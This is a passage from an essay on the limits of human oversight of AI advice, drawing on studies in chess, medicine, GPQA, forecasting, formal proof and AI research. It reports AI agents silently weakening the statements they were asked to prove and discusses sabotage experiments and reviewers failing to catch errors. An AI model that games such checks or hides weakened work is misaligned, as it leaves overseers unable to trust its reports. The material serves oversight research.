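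The divided questions were also a weak test of decomposition. On one set of cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. Offering three answers left more to the person, but people seldom made use of the alternatives. In two of the tasks, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

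Neither study involved AI far beyond human level. Jain and colleagues got their improvement by finding questions on which people were still better than the AI. That method stops working if advisers improve until no such questions remain, or until their confidence no longer shows where those questions are. The result with quotations may last longer, because people could judge the quotations for themselves.

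### Who checks the helpers

Whatever a helper tells the chemist is also advice. If one AI system summarises the derivation and another reports that the summary is accurate, she has to check the second report or trust it, and adding a third system would only postpone the problem. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares a person in this position to a king with all-seeing ministers. The king is supposed to make the decisions, but his ministers summarise the facts and predict the results for him, which gives them almost unlimited influence over what he decides.

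Extra helpers, like extra proof checkers, also add little if they share the same faults. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. A person can therefore be a useful check on an AI system even when another AI system is more accurate than she is, as long as the help she receives doesn't lead her to repeat its mistakes.

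The chain of checks has to end somewhere, and it matters which link a person can still confirm, which might be a certificate, a street trial or a quotation. If a helper quotes a measurement of lead in another town, the chemist can open the report and find the number. But opening the report won't show her whether the helper left out another one that contradicts it. A rival helper could look for one, and if it finds one, she can read it herself without having to trust the rival.

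If a rival AI finds no report that contradicts the advice, the user still has to trust the rival, because finding nothing is evidence only to the extent that the rival would have found such a report if one existed. When an argument is obfuscated, even an honest and capable critic may be unable to point to the flaw, so the critic's failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

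## Evidence from fields where machines have overtaken experts

In some fields the right answers are already known or emerge later, so researchers can measure whether a person's check still improves accuracy. They let a machine answer a set of questions alone, then show its answers to a person who may overrule them, and compare the two sets of results. If overruling makes the results worse, an institution would do better to follow the machine without review, even if its reviewers believe they are helping.

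### When overruling a machine pays

Let p be the share of questions that the machine gets right, f the false-alarm rate, and c the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones. With the person in charge, the share of right answers is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if

c/f > p/(1 − p)

The right side is 4 for a machine that is right 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of any machine's mistakes and spoils a tenth of its right answers:

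| Machine alone | With the reviewer in charge |
|---|---|
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 89.6% |

Her skill never changes, but she improves the results only until the machine is right about 83% of the time. Beyond that, she makes them worse. Even in the last row she has not reached the verification threshold, because she is still at least five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Her doubts would be a good reason to get a second opinion or run a trial, but not to replace the machine's answer with her own. A person can therefore fail the overruling test well before she loses all ability to check.

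### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, so the pooled results come close to testing what happens when people can overrule an AI.

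The effects below are measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

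People did better with the AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The last two rows show that the combination did better than people alone where people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to recognise fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. To get from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

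The pattern is a correlation across very different experiments, and about 85% of the results come from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options. When people created something, such as a text or a picture, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), though that could be chance. Only three experiments gave each side the parts of the task it did best, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to be strong evidence.

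In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 measured the gain over unaided people, so most research on working with AI can't show whether the person was adding anything.

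AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, using a different company's model, found no errors in the numbers extracted from the 30 papers it checked. The result agrees with the 2024 analysis, which was done by hand. That is some reassurance, but it isn't an independent replication.

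### Chess teams

Chess is the usual example of people improving a machine's results. In freestyle chess, players may consult any computer during a game. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* describes how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005. They knew what to ask their machines and when to override them. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone.

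People disagree about how long this lasted. The same article dates the end to the mid-2010s, after which the human was "just adding noise". *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern Branwen's forecast that in any field, a team of human and machine will be useful for no more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. A commenter objected that one can't generalise so easily from games with a limited set of moves and no hidden information. Branwen replied that it was Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen who had generalised from chess, when the teams were winning.

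The evidence on dates is poor. The largest series of freestyle tournaments held eight events between 2005 and 2008, so it ended before the period in dispute. A fair comparison would also need to give the team and the lone engine the same hardware, since a team with three computers may be winning because of the computers. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, examines the quality of the moves. An older version used the program Rybka 3 to analyse freestyle games and games that computers had played alone. In any such analysis, the analysing program has to be stronger than the players. If a person correctly overruled an engine of the same generation as the analysing program, that program might well rate the move as a mistake.

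In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may generally use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran of the game, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points. The essayist won a major tournament by a wide margin as late as 1996, because the engines on sale were still too weak to matter much. Now nearly all the top games are draws. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, one player says that the international federation is experimenting with imposed openings at a high level, because otherwise every game would end in a draw.

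These draws don't prove that the human contributes nothing, because a slightly better player can't win if neither side makes a losing mistake. Differences between players show again when the opening puts one side in difficulty. But whatever people still add is rarely enough to win a game, even though they have the time and motive to add it, so they are more likely limited by ability than by effort.

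Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts still chose a different move from it in 54% of the puzzles, which gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to overrule a modern engine well. If they had overruled 54% of AlphaZero's correct moves and corrected every one of its mistakes, their changes would have helped overall only if it was wrong in more than a third of such positions.

### Doctors who consult AI

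Doctors in trials have had much less time than correspondence players. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

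The AI alone scored much higher than the doctors, who would have done better by copying its answers. But the doctors had to decide what to ask, and some may never have seen the answer that the researchers got from the model, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they wrongly overruled it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), removed that problem. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, list where it and the doctor disagreed, and comment on both views. Seventy doctors took part:

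| Who diagnosed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant. The doctors did much better with the AI's help, but there is no sign that their input improved on the AI's own performance. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

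The trial also exposed a weakness in AI second opinions. In a sample of cases where the doctor wrote first, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped this fully only 3% of the time. A second opinion that follows the first so closely is less likely to catch its mistakes.

A wider review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors using AI did not consistently outperform it, but Wang and colleagues call the evidence highly uncertain. Nearly all of these comparisons also favour the AI in one respect, because they use written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and decided which findings to mention. *Real-Time Artificial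 Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials have used written material like this, not live consultations.

### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

Some researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see what doctors do when it is wrong, which average scores don't show. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

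The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the first group's cases contained an error. If these doctors did as well as the other group on the rest, the planted errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on the cases with errors.

This result alone doesn't show whether the doctors could have caught the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment that comes closer to showing this. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

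| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but more experienced readers did better when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced readers gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, on a task that is part of their daily work. Much of this failure probably came from lack of effort or misplaced trust, because nothing in the images was beyond the profession's knowledge. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites similar results for pilots in flight-simulator studies, with error rates of around 55% even when the information needed to catch the fault was available.

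If the problem is effort, a warning should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Doctors who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the traffic light was based on ratings from three other AI systems, so a doctor who rejected a recommendation because of a red light may have checked it more carefully or just deferred to a different machine.

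People's ability to check advice matters too. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit. Effort and ability are hard to separate, because people tend to stop trying when checking gets difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

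### Graduate-level science questions

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that David Rein and colleagues designed in 2023, separates ability from effort more clearly. Specialists wrote the questions, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. The team wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so it needed questions that an intelligent outsider couldn't answer by searching the web.

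Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25%. The outsiders clearly tried, so most of the gap reflects what they could do in the time.

GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, a little better than the outsiders and far below the experts. By 2026 the leading model scored roughly 94%, according to the World Economic Forum. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because developers usually report results on a subset of 198 questions, but models have clearly overtaken the experts.

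The published scores don't include a test of experts overruling the model, but they allow a rough estimate of the result. Suppose an expert is right 65% of the time and a model 94%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would be right and the expert wrong on 329, and the expert would be right and the model wrong on 39. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would therefore spoil about eight right answers for each wrong one she corrected. She might still improve the results if she overruled it only when she was very sure. A good argument from the model might also help her, or even an outsider, recognise the right option.

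### Forecasting

Specialists wrote the answer key for GPQA, but forecasting questions have no answer key until the outcomes are known. Entrants in a seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting website, give probabilities for events that will be settled within months. An AI system won one of these cups in 2026.

That victory is good evidence that the system forecasts better than most people who enter, though a single tournament also involves luck. The victory doesn't show whether a person could have improved the system's forecasts. To find out, the organisers would need to score both the system's probabilities and a person's revisions of them.

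A common score for probability forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the system gives 80% and a person lowers this to 60%, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.16 if the event happens and improves from 0.64 to 0.36 if it doesn't. On average, the revision improves the score if the true chance was below 70%, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether it was. Even over 100 independent questions that the system put at 80%, anywhere from 72 to 88 of the events could easily happen if the system were perfectly calibrated.

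Outcomes can therefore show whether a forecaster is good on average, but only after many questions. Until somebody runs the comparison, we also can't tell whether a person who fails to improve the system's forecasts lacks ability or effort.

### Open-ended research

In AI research, experts could still tell in 2026 that the machine's work was bad. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

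They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One author called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

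AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing tool did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human experts differed from the AI reviewers mainly in knowing which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed these alongside many minor complaints.

The experiment is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approach to defend. Both papers were bad, so the experiment tested only whether reviewers would reject bad work, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, but it applies to the human ones too. Nobody yet knows how often these experts would reject a good AI paper, especially one that used an approach they hadn't considered.

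The authors had also spent months on the same questions, which few people who receive advice have done. More capable models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to test newer systems. If those systems produce better papers, the same method could show when the original authors can no longer judge them.

### The fields compared

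| Field | Who checked | Feedback | Did human overruling help? | Ability or effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Players using engines | The result of the game | Yes in 2005, probably little or not at all now | Mostly ability |
| Medical cases | Doctors, usually with about ten minutes a case | An expert marking scheme, applied afterwards | No clear gain over the AI alone | Both, with much of it effort |
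| GPQA | Experts, and outsiders with web access | An answer key | Untested, and unlikely if experts overrule often | Ability, for the outsiders |
| Forecasting | Nobody in a formal test | Outcomes, weeks or months later | Untested | Unknown |
| AI research | Authors who had studied the same question | The authors' own judgement | Untested, but they rejected both weak papers | No failure to explain |

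The clearest evidence that people have stopped adding anything to the machine's answers comes from chess and written medical cases, where somebody could mark the answers. Checkmate settles a chess game, and in mathematics a formal proof either passes the checker or doesn't. The water company has no such test for the advice to replace its pipes. It can't see what would have happened to the town if it had kept the old ones, so it can't count how often its chemist was right to overrule the system. Its records would look much the same whether her interventions had made its decisions worse for years or saved it from serious mistakes.

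## Whether the threshold arrives gradually or suddenly

The water company's records may not show when its chemist's checks stop working, so it matters how quickly they stop. If her ability to tell right advice from wrong fades over ten years, the company can hire specialists or build a test site in the meantime. If she loses that ability between one version of the AI system and the next, the company may not find out until there is lead in the water.

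### Small mistakes in long arguments

Suppose the chemist judges any one step of an argument correctly 99% of the time, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect her judgement of the others. The chance that she judges all n steps correctly is then 0.99^n. The table gives that chance for a single reading, and for two readings under different assumptions.

| Steps | One reading | Two readings, unrelated mistakes | Two readings, half of her mistakes repeat |
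|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 0.6% |

Long arguments defeat her mostly through false alarms. If one step is wrong, she still has a 99% chance of spotting it, however long the argument is. But she also objects to about ten of every 1,000 right steps. If she rejects an argument whenever she objects to any step, she will reject nearly every long argument, right or wrong. Comparing arguments that have one wrong step with arguments that have none, the difference between her detection rate and her false-alarm rate is

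d − f = 0.98 × 0.99^(n − 1)

This is about 0.9 for ten steps, 0.36 for 100 and almost zero for 1,000. She could learn to treat her objections as mistakes, but then she would also dismiss the correct one.

How suddenly her chance of judging every step correctly falls depends on how fast the arguments grow. If they get ten steps longer each year, the chance shrinks annually by about a tenth of its value and never drops abruptly. If they double in length each year, most of the fall happens within a few years. The chance is 67% at 40 steps, 45% at 80, 20% at 160 and 4% at 320.

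Re-reading can lessen this effect. Suppose she reads the argument twice and resolves every step where her two readings differ. If her mistakes are unrelated, she misses only those she makes both times, and she can handle 1,000 steps about as reliably as she handled ten. But some mistakes come from things she doesn't know, and she will repeat them on a second reading. If half of her mistakes are like this, re-reading hardly helps with 1,000 steps. Other readers know different things, so they may catch mistakes she would repeat. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

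Redundancy can also come from the argument itself. Suppose three separate 100-step arguments support the same advice, and the chemist accepts the advice if any of them passes. If all three are sound, at least one passes about 75% of the time. A single sound argument of 300 steps would pass only 5% of the time. If each of the three contains a wrong step, the chance that any of them passes is about 1%.

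Much technical advice lacks this slack. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* describes a UCLA mathematics institute's project on estimates about prime numbers. A minor slip in the argument usually doesn't invalidate estimates that leave their constants unspecified. When mathematicians calculate the constants exactly, a single arithmetic error can make every later estimate untrustworthy. Advice to use a dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre is similarly vulnerable to a single error.

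### Steep falls in single fields, a gentle slope overall

The company's staff will lose the ability to check advice in some fields long before others. Suppose there are ten fields, and in each the staff catch 80% of wrong advice until the AI system reaches a certain level, which differs by field, and 10% after that. If the system passes one of these levels each year, the average detection rate falls by seven points a year, from 80% to 10% over a decade. A manager who watched the average would see a gradual decline, but the engineer in charge of the pipes would see the rate for pipes fall by 70 points in one year.

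Fields do differ this much in how people can check them, and so do parts of the same piece of work. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that anyone can run a candidate program or rerun a calculation, but only experts can judge whether an idea is new or where a physical approximation stops being valid. Formal proof has also spread unevenly. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) counts about 160 papers a month on formalisation in September 2026, up from about 15 in early 2024. Very few concern numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximating the solutions of equations by computer. Simulating water flow through pipes depends on these methods, so the company has gained less from this growth than number theorists have.

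The average also stays smooth only if the fields fail at different times. But the same AI system may advise the company in all ten. If a new version passes five of the levels at once, the average falls by 35 points on the day the company installs it.

### Changes without a halfway stage

A new version can also cross the threshold without being more capable than the old one, if the threshold itself drops. This could happen if a developer replaced a model that reasons in text with one that reasons in vectors, because people would suddenly lose the chance to read the reasoning behind every hard answer.

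A new training method can cause a similar jump, as training on human approval did in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. New concepts are a third source of jumps, because there is little between a reaction the chemist knows and one she has never heard of.

Each of these changes can be less abrupt than it sounds. Developers can let a model compute a little more between words, as looped designs do, without giving up text altogether. An unfamiliar reaction affects only the arguments that use it, and the chemist may be able to learn it in a week. But a steady record gives little warning of such changes, because the cause isn't present in the earlier versions.

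### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have similarly argued about whether abilities themselves appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that the suddenness was a mirage, which appeared only when researchers used certain measures. Take a sum whose answer has ten digits, and suppose that a model's chance of getting each digit right improves steadily as the model grows. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer shows something quite different:

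| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think that the larger models had suddenly learned to add.

Some jumps in ability remain when the measure changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) disputes the claim that the jumps are a mirage. It uses a retrieval task that, at a given level of difficulty, a Transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps, but that on some tasks, copies of the same model trained from different random starting settings split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

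The chemist's chance of judging a long argument correctly follows the same arithmetic as the ten-digit sum. The all-or-nothing measure matters here because the company has to accept or reject the whole recommendation. The steep fall is therefore real for the company, even if her skill on single steps hardly changes. But if the fall comes from a smooth change in something simpler, as the mirage argument holds, the company can measure the simpler thing. By testing the chemist on 1,000 separate steps, it could estimate that she gets about 99% right and work out, before any 300-step arguments arrive, that they will be too much for her. Such tests would not predict a jump caused by an extra layer or a switch away from text.

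### When the threshold moves outwards

Better AI can also make more advice checkable. In mathematics this happened very quickly in 2026. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, Tao posted on 21 June that over the previous few weeks AI had completed almost every formalisation task he had issued for the number theory network, usually within hours. Until shortly before then, volunteers fluent in both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks.

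"Weeks to hours" may overstate the change somewhat, because the weeks included the wait for volunteers. In January, Tao (2026) had already thanked contributors in the discussion thread *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* for "an immense amount of progress in just over 24 hours", which left one part of the project nearly done. Even so, a project leader who had to wait for volunteers in spring no longer had to in summer.

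The 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem also came from an abrupt change, though apparently not a change of model. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for results others have already proved. Dozens of agents then wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. He now expects people to formalise new research as it appears.

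Cost matters as well as speed. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that used publicly available models. After a preparatory phase, the main work took just over two weeks, and the AI subscriptions and rented servers cost about $25,000. Hales's project to formalise the Kepler proof took eleven years. A university department that could not have paid for a formal proof in 2024 might be able to commission one now.

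People still have to check the formal statement and the rest of what *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods, calls the "human-readable end" of an argument. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes weakened the statement they were supposed to prove, or changed its numerical meaning, without telling anyone. The most effective remedy tested was to have experts write down beforehand exactly what the quantities meant and which assumptions the agents could make. The agents proved individual steps well once experts had fixed this framework, but were unreliable at designing it.

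The proofs were also harder to use than to certify. Tao reported that AI-written proofs ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and that reading and organising them had become the bottleneck. In his slides *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) calls a formalisation a "bare proof" if it establishes a theorem but is hard to build into anything else.

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao suggests that the amount of AI power people can usefully apply is roughly proportional to how strict their verification is. If so, the same advance can move the threshold in opposite directions in different fields. A stronger model lets number theorists check more, because it can write proofs in Lean. But it may leave experimental scientists able to check a smaller share of what they receive, because a laboratory that can test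 ten theories a year can still test only ten. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* quotes him as saying that people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, which somebody then has to evaluate.

### Whether anyone would notice

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that in many fields, measuring an AI adviser's capability won't warn a company that the adviser is surpassing human experts, because people score AI systems against human judgement. In 1970, researchers could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. By the late 1990s, the grandmasters' preferred moves were no longer always the winning ones, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Researchers could still measure chess programs by having them play each other, but medicine and most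 other fields have no such contest.

Suppose specialists label 1,000 scans and get 50 of them wrong. Measured against these labels, a system that is right about every patient scores 95%, while one that copies the specialists' mistakes scores 100%. Manheim gives the example of a system that loses points for detecting a cancer no doctor can see yet. Nobody would learn that the system was right unless someone checked a year later whether the patient had developed a cancer doctors could diagnose, which he thinks is unlikely.

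Treatment is even harder. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is unsafe for the patient, they will refuse to give it, so there will be no outcome to learn from. The water company would have the same problem each time its chemist rejected good advice.

Even when outcomes appear, they can favour the wrong side for a long time. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Dwarkesh Patel notes that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the Sun, predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. Someone who checked advice only by its early results would have rejected Copernicus's model.

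Manheim's argument is convincing when applied to measuring how far a system exceeds human level, but the company needs to know how often its own chemist catches wrong advice. It can estimate this without knowing how capable the adviser is. Researchers can also extend the measurement of capability. Tao describes the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and experts grade AI systems' answers. In the second batch, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Such a test can continue as long as people keep solving new problems themselves, but it can't include a problem that no person has solved.

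Sometimes tests become too short to measure a model's ability before people become unable to judge its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, although a correction in March lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would raise this limit, but somebody has to write them and pay skilled people to attempt them.

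The horizon therefore at least quadrupled in well under a year. It measures the length of tasks, and the arguments behind advice may not grow at the same rate. If they did, they could go from 80 steps to 320 in the same period. The chemist's chance of judging every step correctly would then fall from 45% to 4%, and this might happen before her employer finished its annual review.

### The gap between oversight needed and oversight achieved

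AI companies may face this problem early because they are handing their own research to AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets. The paper distinguishes the oversight people achieve from the oversight they are capable of, since a company may have able reviewers and tools but decide not to spend the time or money using them.

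Automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it gets. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave more detailed records than human researchers do, can help with monitoring, and may eventually make fewer errors. Automation can also free people to spend more time on review. But AI systems produce more work that needs checking, some of it may be harder to understand, and each decision may matter more if progress is faster. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and a company that needs fewer researchers will have fewer reviewers.

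Steady growth in the volume of AI work can sharply reduce the share of faulty work that people catch, even if no single piece becomes harder to check. Suppose a company's staff can review 1,000 pieces of work a week and catch 80% of the faulty ones. Its AI systems produce 500 pieces a week, and this doubles every four months. For the first four months, the staff can review everything. After eight months they can review only half the work, so they catch 40% of the faulty pieces. After a year they can review only a quarter and catch 20%. The company would miss this decline if it measured only how well its staff did on the work they reviewed, because that figure would still be 80%.

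### Signs of an approaching threshold

Falling agreement among expert reviewers is one possible sign that advice is becoming too hard for them to check. If two reviewers each judge advice correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a yes-or-no verdict about 90% of the time. At 75% accuracy they agree about 62% of the time, and if both are guessing, 50%. But experts also disagree more when a company sends them harder questions, which may be sensible. It is more dangerous to take high agreement as proof that reviewers can still check the advice. Two reviewers who find the same bad argument convincing will agree, and a system trained on human approval may get better at producing such arguments. Reviewers will also agree if they approve everything without reading it.

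Planted errors can test a whole company, not just a single reviewer. For AI research, Chan and colleagues propose experiments in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage a project, for example by hiding a backdoor or manipulating results, and record how often the company's normal oversight catches it. They rate the feasibility of these experiments as low to moderate, because running them safely requires a sealed copy of the company's working environment. The copy may be unrealistic, and a system told to cheat may do it differently from one that cheats unprompted. Neither will behave like a system that makes an honest mistake about chemistry.

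A company can also look back at finished work. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects at each level of oversight. If reviewed work has as many defects as unreviewed work, the review is probably doing nothing. But review might still be useful if managers sent the riskiest work to reviewers, so the comparison is fairest when managers choose the work at random. The count also includes only defects that somebody eventually finds. Defects that reviewers can't recognise may never be recorded, in which case the recorded defect rate would be lowest where checking had failed most completely.

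The rate at which reviewers reject advice is the easiest sign to collect but the hardest to interpret, because it falls both when the adviser improves and when reviewers can no longer see what is wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together. A falling rejection rate is reassuring if reviewers still catch planted errors, and a bad sign if they don't.

How quickly a company can read these signs depends on whether the change is gradual or sudden. Suppose the water company plants 20 errors each quarter in the advice its chemist checks. If she tends to catch 80% of them, she will find about 16, but anything from 13 to 19 would be normal. If her rate fell to 70%, she would find about 14, which is within that range, so the company would need several quarters of results to be confident that her rate had fallen. A fall to 30%, or about six errors, would be obvious from a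 single quarter's results, but by then she might have spent up to three months approving advice she could no longer check.

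## Advice on strategy and values, and what trust would require

The water company could plant errors in its chemist's work because somebody knew the right answers. Governments have no answer key for many of their largest decisions. Suppose an AI system advises a country to accept an arms-control treaty with its main rival. Each side has about 450 long-range missiles, and the treaty would limit both to 300 for fifteen years. Each could inspect 12 of the other's 60 declared missile sites every year, and either could withdraw at six months' notice. (The countries, the treaty and its numbers are invented.)

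Officials may be unable to check this advice even if the AI system is no better at strategy than an experienced diplomat.

### What the outcome of a treaty reveals

The water company could treat a few streets before the whole town, but the government can't try the treaty on a few of the rival's bases, and many of the officials who took the advice will have retired before the results are in. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly went on to build a huge biological weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989, so anyone who had graded the treaty's advocates after ten years would have relied on false information.

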